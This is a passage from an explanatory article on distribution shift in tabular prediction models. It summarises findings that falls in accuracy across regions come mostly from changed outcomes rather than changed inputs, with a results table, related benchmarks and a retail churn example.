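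Liu and colleagues applied the method to 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of the pairs, changed outcomes caused more than half the fall. The table shows eight examples. Its last column gives R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that old accuracy explains, across 22 methods with 200 configurations each.

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Part due to changed outcomes | R² |
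|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
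| Income, younger to older Californians (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In all six examples of a move to a new place, a measure defined on the inputs would have missed more than half of the drop in performance. The one shift over time was mostly a change in inputs. This is consistent with the health survey, where the shift was also over time and stability on the core variables identified the right model. Such measures therefore seem better suited to predicting next year's performance in the same place than performance in a new state, although one example of a shift over time is weak evidence.

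The last column also shows that held-out accuracy predicts performance fairly well when the inputs change, which is when measures on Z work best. Those measures are still not redundant, because a high R² across thousands of models, many of them poor, is little evidence that held-out accuracy can correctly rank three good models whose error rates differ by less than half a point.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) seems to conflict with these results, since it reports a linear trend between accuracy before and after a shift across its 15 tasks. The mix of shifts may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues found that several popular data sets, when split by sex and race, contain only mild changes in inputs and almost no change in outcomes. A benchmark of such shifts will make ordinary accuracy look more reliable than it is.

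Averages over a whole population can also hide changes in outcomes that affect only a few people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* first searches for subgroups in which either kind of shift has caused a large loss in performance, and then for the variables behind that loss.

Recording a missing variable can sometimes turn a change in outcomes into a change in inputs. For incomes in California and Puerto Rico, the missing variable was how well people speak English. Liu and colleagues found that outcomes changed most among people with a college education and full-time jobs in fields such as management, finance and law, where language matters. Without English ability as a variable, accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico; with it, accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 79.7%. An analyst who had included English ability in both the model and Z could have measured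 stability against most of this shift in advance. But it is hard to know which variable is missing before the model fails. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) proposes making up for missing variables by having a language model encode each record together with background information about the new setting.

Companies often discover a change in outcomes only after the outcomes arrive. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large US online retailer that used a model to predict which customers would leave. After waiting a few months to see who left, the company found that the model had become much less accurate for customers who joined after a marketing campaign. The company could have seen at once from its records that the campaign had changed the mix of customers, but analysts looking back also found a second major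 type of shift.

A small labelled sample from the new setting can reveal such a problem sooner. Liu and colleagues found that even a little validation data from the new setting "goes a long way". With 250 labelled cases, an accuracy of about 75% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so a fall as large as the one between California and Puerto Rico would be hard to miss.
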